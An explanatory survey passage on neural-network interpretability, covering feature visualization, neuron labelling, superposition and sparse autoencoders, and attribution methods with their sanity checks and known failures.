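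Researchers therefore restrict the image, a technique they call regularization. The simplest approach penalizes high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The computer can maximize A(x) − λ Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², where the sum runs over neighbouring pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It can also blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods remove noise but also weaken real edges.

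Another family of methods selects for images that still activate the neuron after small changes. Before each step, the computer randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, by up to 16 pixels, 5 degrees and 5 percent in the article's recipe. This eliminates patterns that activate the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

The third family uses a learned prior, a second model that has learned what photographs look like. For example, the computer might search only among images that an image-generating network can produce. These methods give the most realistic pictures, but it can be hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the second model.

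Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed how gradient ascent moves through the space of images. They described the image as a mixture of waves, scaled so that coarse and fine patterns had equal energy, and took each step by adjusting those waves. This improved the pictures a great deal, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

### Created images and photographs

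The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly show what correlates with high activation, but not necessarily what causes it. If they all show dogs on grass, the neuron might respond to the dogs, the grass or both. In an image optimized to activate the neuron, every feature is there because it raised the activation or because of the regularization, so an image of fur without grass is evidence that the neuron responds to the dogs.

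Gradient ascent usually gives a single extreme example, whereas a set of photographs covers many kinds of input and the whole range from weak to strong activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert partly addressed this by creating several images at once and adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. One neuron's single image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes and one curved upward, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur. They checked this against photographs, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, and found that it was broadly right.

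Later experiments measured how much the created images help. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82 percent of the time with created images and 92 percent with photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The created images were therefore informative, but photographs, supposedly the cruder method, worked better for this task.

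Geirhos and colleagues (2023) described a more serious problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. They altered networks so that feature visualization produced whatever pictures they chose, while the networks still responded to natural photographs as before. This works because the images that feature visualization creates are unlike photographs, so a network can contain one set of connections that matters for photographs and another that matters only during feature visualization. They also found that unaltered networks process created images very differently from natural ones. Someone inspecting a network supplied by others therefore can't rely on feature visualization alone, and even if the supplier is honest, the picture may reflect behaviour that never occurs in use.

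### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

With feature visualization, a person has to judge what the picture shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a score in *Network Dissection*. They merged several collections of labelled images into one covering 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts the labels mark the exact pixels.

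They ran all the images through a network and recorded where each neuron was active. For every neuron they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions, enlarged its activation map to the size of the image, and took everything above that level as the neuron's active region. They then compared this region with the pixels labelled with each concept:

score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them).

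Suppose a neuron is active over 400 pixels of an image, the label "lamp" covers 500, and 100 pixels belong to both. The two regions together cover 400 + 500 − 100 = 800 pixels, so the score is 100/800 = 0.125. In practice, Bau and colleagues counted pixels over the whole collection rather than one image. They called a neuron a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and if several concepts passed, they kept the highest-scoring one.

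That threshold is far above the overlap that chance would produce, although two regions of equal size reach it when they share only about 8 percent of their pixels. If a concept covers 0.5 percent of all pixels and a neuron is active at an unrelated 0.5 percent, the expected score is about 0.0025. A neuron with a modest score can also be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a neuron that scored 0.09 for airplanes in VGG-16, a network trained to classify scenes. Although the network was trained without airplane labels, a simple cut-off on that neuron's activation distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

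Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting the different concepts that passed the threshold, so ten dog detectors count once. The 2020 study found detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

The 2017 study also used human raters to measure the share of neurons that have a clear meaning. People had written descriptions of the neurons in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, and other people judged whether each description fitted the image patches that activated the neuron most. These raters then judged the automatic labels for the neurons whose descriptions had passed.

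| Convolutional layer | Neurons with an accepted human description | Automatic labels judged to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% |

In the last layer, people accepted a description for about three quarters of the neurons, and the automatic method found a fitting label for a little over half of all neurons in that layer. The method did worst in the first layer because its list of concepts had too few words for simple patterns. For example, it labeled as "crosswalk" what people saw as "horizontal lines".

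The method is also biased because it gives each neuron one label and considers only its strongest activations. It can therefore report a neuron as a dog detector when the neuron also responds to something else. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows one InceptionV1 neuron that is active on both horses and dogs, and another that is active on both white ellipsoids and jets, which have less in common.

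### The sentiment neuron

The best-known meaningful neuron of the period came from a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predicted the next. It was trained without labels showing which reviews were favourable. Its hidden layer had 4,096 neurons, and training took about a month.

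They then trained a simple classifier to judge from these 4,096 activations whether a review was positive, with a penalty that pushed the classifier to use few of them. One neuron stood out. After the network read a film review from IMDB, its value tended to fall into one of two separate groups, one for good reviews and one for bad. A single cut-off on that value classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons.

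The comparison shows that the other 4,095 neurons add little when the sentiment neuron is available. Radford and colleagues inferred that nearly all the network's information about sentiment was in that one number. This doesn't quite follow, because the other neurons might contain much of the same information. Only a test without the sentiment neuron would show whether they do.

They also held the neuron at +1 while the network generated text, and it produced favourable reviews. When they held it at −1, the network produced complaints, although some contained a cheerful sentence. Changing the neuron changed the output, so the neuron wasn't just a by-product of the calculation. This is stronger evidence than any overlap or accuracy score. But the network had been trained only on reviews, where sentiment helps to predict almost every sentence, and one striking neuron out of 4,096 is weak evidence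 about the rest.

### Neurons and random directions

Researchers already had reason to doubt that neurons were the right things to label. The activations of a layer with n neurons can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. If φ(x) is the list of activations for image x and v is a list of weights, the dot product of φ(x) with v gives the activation along the direction v. A single neuron's activation is the case where v has a 1 in that neuron's place and zeros elsewhere.

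Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in activation space. They used AlexNet and a network that recognized handwritten digits. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most, and for each random direction, the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with it. The two kinds of image set looked equally coherent to them. One random direction, for example, picked out digits with a round stroke at the top. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole, and that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

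Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with their score. They replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet with 256 random directions at right angles to each other, which amounts to rotating the space. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and give the same outputs. The number of concepts that passed the threshold fell by 80 percent, though it should have stayed about the same if neurons were no more interpretable than random directions. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. On their project page, Bau and colleagues wrote that this contradicted "the prevailing wisdom".

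The two experiments' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images, whereas the score covers the whole collection. Almost any direction has a few top images with something in common. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a random direction all seemed to show heads, but the direction matched heads poorly over the full set. Neurons probably have a special status because ReLU acts on each of them separately, so a network can cleanly switch off a neuron but not an arbitrary direction.

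However, a network can perform well without meaningful neurons, so its accuracy does not show how interpretable its neurons are. Zhou and colleagues rotated a late layer of a scene classifier and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy was 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent when they retrained without the rotation. They also found that a network trained with batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, had far fewer concept detectors but slightly higher accuracy.

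Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought their experience fitted both results, since random directions often seemed meaningful to them, but less often than neurons did. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a direction for black-and-white mosaics. But there are infinitely many directions, and they wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" or whether particularly meaningful ones existed.

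### Deleting neurons

A neuron can have a clear meaning and still contribute little to the network's output. To find out how much neurons contribute, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted them, by fixing the activation at zero and measuring how much worse the network performed. They compared the damage with the neuron's class selectivity,

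(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A neuron with an average of 9 for images of ships and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

Researchers liked to display selective neurons, but in tests on three image datasets, deleting these neurons did little or no more harm to a network's performance than deleting others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the harm from deleting it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to do less harm. On ImageNet, deleting selective neurons did no more harm than deleting others.

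Morcos and colleagues also studied the random-label puzzle by deleting growing numbers of neurons from trained networks. Networks trained on random labels lost their training accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same true labels, those that did worst on new images also depended more on individual neurons. Across 192 networks trained with various settings, robustness to deletion had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. This is a rare case in which a measurement inside a network helped distinguish memorization from learning without new test images, although they cautioned that the result might not hold for more complicated data.

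Their result about selective neurons needs careful interpretation. As they acknowledged, class selectivity isn't the same as having a clear meaning. A perfect snow detector would be active for ski slopes, glaciers and igloos, so it would be only modestly selective for any one class. Deletion can also mislead, because if two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone does no harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment that removed many neurons together and suggested that selectivity does help. Average accuracy over all classes can also hide a large loss in one class.

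The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues showed how large such a loss can be. They ranked VGG-16's 512 late-layer neurons by how much each contributed to telling ski resorts from other scenes. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting those four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, and deleting the top 20 reduced it to 53.5, barely above the 50 percent that guessing would give. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. When they deleted the other 492 neurons instead, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 percent. Other classes gave similar results, and neurons that mattered to many classes matched concepts more closely than those that mattered to one or none. An average over classes and an index of class selectivity are therefore both poorly suited to showing that some meaningful neurons are important for classification.

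Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective neurons by adding a term to the training error that rewards or punishes selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks could do without selectivity and in some cases worked better without it, which made selectivity in single neurons a possible "red herring". *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters for learning early in training. These experiments are about what networks could learn, so researchers studying a trained network still have to find out what its neurons do.

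### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons don't fit any single description. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) created images to activate neurons in the late layers of an image classifier. For some of these neurons, the images mixed unrelated things, such as a yellow dog and a bathtub. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert created a varied set of images for it, some showed the faces of cats and foxes and others showed cars.

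In 2020, Olah and colleagues returned to this neuron in *Zoom In* and reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether it detects something subtle that cats and cars share, but rejected this because the images created to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork separately. They called such neurons polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, but they are a bigger problem for reading weights. Suppose a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings. There are 25 possible connections between meanings, such as "cat face makes wheel more likely", but only one weight. A positive weight may be useful for one of the 25 pairs and have unwanted effects on the other 24, which other weights have to cancel. A reader can't tell from the weight alone which pair it is useful for.

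Olah and colleagues also traced the mixing from one layer to the next. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that, as far as they could tell, responds only to cars. It responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view combined with wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, which rules out the explanation that it couldn't tell them apart. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as a car and a dog seldom appear at the same place in a photograph, later layers can distinguish them by the pattern over several neurons.

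### How superposition works

For example, a layer of two neurons can store three features, A, B and C. The two activations are coordinates in a plane, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 at 120 degrees to the other two: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The layer holds the sum of the arrows for the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's arrow and applies ReLU. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −0.5.

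| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B at strength 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A at strength 1, B at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C at strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the reading is perfect, because ReLU turns the two values of −0.5 into zero. When two are present, each weakens the other, and a feature half as strong as the other is read as zero. When all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the layer looks the same as if none were there. The arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, because all three features affect the first neuron and both B and C affect the second.

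In n dimensions, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Zoom In* that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Any two features in a large layer can therefore interfere with each other much less than in the plane.

ReLU is needed here to remove the unwanted −0.5. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that ReLU also prevents a direction from having one fixed effect. Doubling the activations in one layer of a purely linear network would double everything after it, but in a network with ReLUs it may switch some later neurons on or off. Describing such a network as a list of directions is therefore only approximate.

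In 2020 superposition was an explanation of a few observations in one network. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features x through a narrower layer and recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). One network had two neurons for five features, some more important than others. When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. It stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon, when each was absent most of the time. This confirmed that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that superposition is more likely when features are rare. The experiments couldn't show how much superposition there is in a large network, because nobody has a list of a large network's true features.

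### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores many rare features as overlapping directions, it may be possible to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained for this purpose on a layer's activations. For activations x it computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

and training minimizes |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The list f is longer than x, often many times longer. The first term makes x̂ resemble the original activations, and the second keeps most entries of f at zero, so each x has to be rebuilt from a few columns of V. Those columns are the candidate directions. For the plane in the example above, an autoencoder with three hidden neurons could recover A, B and C, provided that they mostly occurred one at a time. This was the kind of method that researchers lacked in 2017.

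In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. People found these features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature, a direction in the model's activation space rather than a single neuron, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. When the researchers held it at a high value, as earlier researchers had done with the sentiment neuron, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

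Later evidence has been less encouraging. The rebuilt activations x̂ leave out part of what the model uses. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's output in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model from different random starting weights, and in one case only about 30 percent of the features matched. If the features were simply the units the network computes with, separate training runs should produce mostly the same ones.

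In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues ran a control similar to the random-label experiment by training autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features' automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. These scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, since part of the structure may come from the text itself.

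Practical tests have produced similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over simpler ways of classifying text from a model's activations. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes trained directly on a model's activations were better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests, particularly requests unlike those in the training examples. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. However, an autoencoder can reveal features that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect.

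## Which parts of an input a decision depends on

Labels for neurons help to describe a network in general, while attribution methods address the narrower question of why it gave a particular answer to a particular input. People can use these methods without knowing what any hidden neuron does. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network that computes a number F(x), such as its score for "goldfish", from an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). An attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of any content. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image. Researchers often display the numbers as a heatmap over the photograph, called a saliency map.

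This definition doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. In their survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a photograph has thousands of pixels but the output is one number, so infinitely many lists of pixel scores add up to that number. Each attribution method is in effect a different way of choosing one list.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

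The simplest choice is the plain gradient,

aᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ,

which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to make saliency maps for image classifiers. The computer gets it from one backward pass to the pixels, as in feature visualization, but leaves the image unchanged. A pixel's score is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Another method multiplies each derivative by the input value:

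aᵢ = xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, multiplying each input by its gradient gives it the score wᵢxᵢ, and the scores add up to the output. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, showed that the scores also add up to the output in any ReLU network whose biases are all zero. In such a network, F(λx) = λF(x) for any positive number λ. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives Σ xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ = F(x).

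Most networks have biases, and then both methods can go wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input, although only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over all the points on a straight line from the baseline to the input:

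aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the line passes through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

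The gradient of 0 correctly shows that a slight change to x would make no difference, whereas the integrated gradients score of 1 accounts for how the output came to differ from its value at the baseline. Integrated gradients scores therefore depend heavily on the baseline. If it is black, every black pixel in the photograph gets a score of exactly zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero, even if the network recognized the object by its black parts.

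Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. This is reasonable if the goal is only to learn which inputs matter. But it also means that integrated gradients can't distinguish between two networks that reach the same outputs by entirely different steps, so they reveal little about how either one works.

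### LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the network's weights. To explain a decision about a photograph, it divides the image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output f from which patches are present. The fit minimizes Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over the altered copies z, where π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. g may use only a few patches, and its weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that LIME fails if the classifier depends on something that no patch contains, such as a sepia tint over the whole photograph. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the random sampling also makes the explanation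 uncertain.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the inputs as the players. The payout is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction (*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, 2019). In principle, the computer adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages the results over every possible order. But an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be ordered in too many ways to try them all. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore estimates the values with a linear fit like LIME's. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Kernel SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent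 of one another, which neighbouring pixels are not.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up scores for the inputs, only the one based on Shapley values has a certain set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved a uniqueness result for integrated gradients, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley method changes the numbers one at a time and averages over both orders. It gives each number ½ because the output rises only when the second change is made. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one to the other seemed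 "somewhat subjective".

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of the pixels (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). It takes the derivatives of a class score S with respect to that layer's activations. For each channel k, with activations Aᵏ, it averages the derivatives over all positions to get a weight αₖ. The map is ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ), which keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. It is coarse because the layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation, which resembles the plain gradient but sets negative derivatives to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass. In an experiment in a shorter *Grad-CAM* paper (2016), guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both had made the same predictions.

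### Horses and a photographer's tag

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that attribution could expose faults that don't show up in test scores. They trained a classifier to sort posts from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the test posts. Using LIME, they found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of 22 percent of the training posts. Of those posts, 99 percent were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3 percent of the time.

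In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The researchers had planted that fault themselves, but Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found one that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear model to hand-designed measurements of the image. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs in 20 categories, the two were about equally good at recognizing horses, scoring 81.60 and 80.45 percent respectively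 on the usual measure.

To see what the classifiers relied on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It passes the output back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If three neurons contribute 5, 3 and 2 to a neuron whose share is 20, they receive 10, 6 and 4. For some horse photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, and the competition's organizers and participants had overlooked them for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

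Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the explanation by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

The faulty classifier in this well-known case was therefore the one that wasn't a neural network, but neural networks can make the same mistake. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports a deep network that learned to use the tags when it was trained to tell these horse photographs from other images. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a different fault in their own network by having a computer group its heatmaps by similar patterns. They had missed it when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. The network needed square images, so they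 had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of blue sky, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

LRP revealed these faults even though it violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown this violation, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the point. A method that violates an axiom can still give a useful hint, provided that someone then checks the hint by changing the input.

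### Faithfulness and the randomization tests

A saliency map is faithful if it highlights the pixels that the network's output depended on, and plausible if it highlights the pixels a person would expect. The horse heatmaps attracted attention because they were implausible. The faithfulness of a map that outlines a horse is harder to judge, because a method that outlined the main object in every photograph would produce the same map regardless of what the network's output depended on.

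Researchers can sometimes check faithfulness by using a model so simple that they already know which inputs it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that used at most ten words for any decision, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words on average. Nobody knows in advance which inputs a large network uses. One common test removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the output may fall because the network has never seen an image with pixels missing. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies within a box drawn around the object, but a faithful map would score poorly if the network relied on the background.

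*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps against a minimum requirement that can be checked without knowing what the correct map looks like. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning.

They started with Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet. In 17 steps, they replaced its weights with random numbers, from the output layer down, until nothing the network had learned was left. After each step they made new saliency maps and compared them with the originals, by eye and with several measures of similarity. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

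The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps barely changed on any network, even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues also made guided backpropagation maps of a skeletal X-ray with two networks, one trained to estimate children's ages from such images and one with random weights. The two maps were practically indistinguishable, so neither would have shown a doctor what the trained network had used.

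Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. The correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to about zero when signs were included but stayed well above zero when they were ignored. Whether these methods passed therefore depended on how the maps were displayed and compared. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the comparison, since on one measure of visual similarity its maps for Inception V3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

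For their other test, Adebayo and colleagues adapted Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment. They trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95 percent, then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed its shape, so an analyst could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working network.

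Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance using a network with one convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. In an even patch of sky they are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. At the edge of a wing the pattern of ReLUs changes and the gradient changes with it, so edges show up in the map even when the weights are random.

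Guided Grad-CAM thus failed a test of faithfulness after doing well in a user study, but the two results are compatible. The method multiplies a Grad-CAM map, which depends on the network's weights, by a guided backpropagation map, which hardly does. The Grad-CAM map may have provided the information that helped people choose the stronger network, while the guided backpropagation map added convincing detail.

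### Replies to the tests

Gupta and Arora responded by designing a method to pass these tests. They noticed that in a network that recognized digits, the gradient-times-input maps for "3", "5" and "7" all showed the shape of the input image. Their method calculates a map for every label and keeps a pixel in the chosen label's map only if its score there is positive and the highest across all the maps, or negative and the lowest. It sets every other pixel to zero.

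With random weights, each of k labels is equally likely to win a given pixel, so the chosen label keeps about 1 in k. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is 0.1 percent of the pixels, and the map is almost blank. In a trained network, the correct label usually scores much higher than the others, and Gupta and Arora argued that this leaves enough pixels for a sensible map. Their method passed the tests, but largely because the competition rule would blank out a random network's map whether or not it picks the right pixels in a trained one. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

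Other researchers questioned what failing a sanity check means. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the poor results of integrated gradients on images to the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, this factor is the photograph itself, and a photograph multiplied by random noise still looks like a photograph. When the researchers left the factor out, the maps for Inception soon looked random as the network's weights were randomized.

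They also ran the tests on BERT, a language model, after training it further to judge whether film reviews were positive. Integrated gradients passed with or without the factor. BERT represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. The positive and negative scores largely cancelled, which removed any trace of the input's shape. A method's result on photographs therefore does not reliably predict its result on text.

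These findings are a partial defense of integrated gradients. By definition, a pixel that equals the baseline contributes nothing in any network, trained or random, so part of the map's shape will persist when the network is randomized. The scores may be correct, but a person who sees a clear outline of a bird will probably conclude that the network recognized the bird, and the outline is not evidence of that. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommended comparing maps made with and without multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline. The same defense doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which has no such multiplication and fails because of how it alters the derivatives. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods.

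### Explanations that change while predictions do not

The randomization tests check for saliency maps that stay the same when they should change. Researchers had already shown the opposite problem, that people can manipulate a map so that it changes while the prediction stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite two 2017 papers that demonstrated this, one by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou and the other by Kindermans and colleagues.

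The one-ReLU network from earlier shows how a tiny change to an input can change the explanation. At x = 0.99, the output of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 0.99 and the gradient is 1. At x = 1.01, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. The output has barely changed, but x, judged by the gradient, has gone from fully responsible to irrelevant. A large network has thousands of such corners, where the gradient changes abruptly, and a small change to a photograph can cross many of them. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite later work by Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who altered explanations with almost invisible changes to the input. Replacing ReLU with a smooth curve of similar shape makes the explanations more stable.

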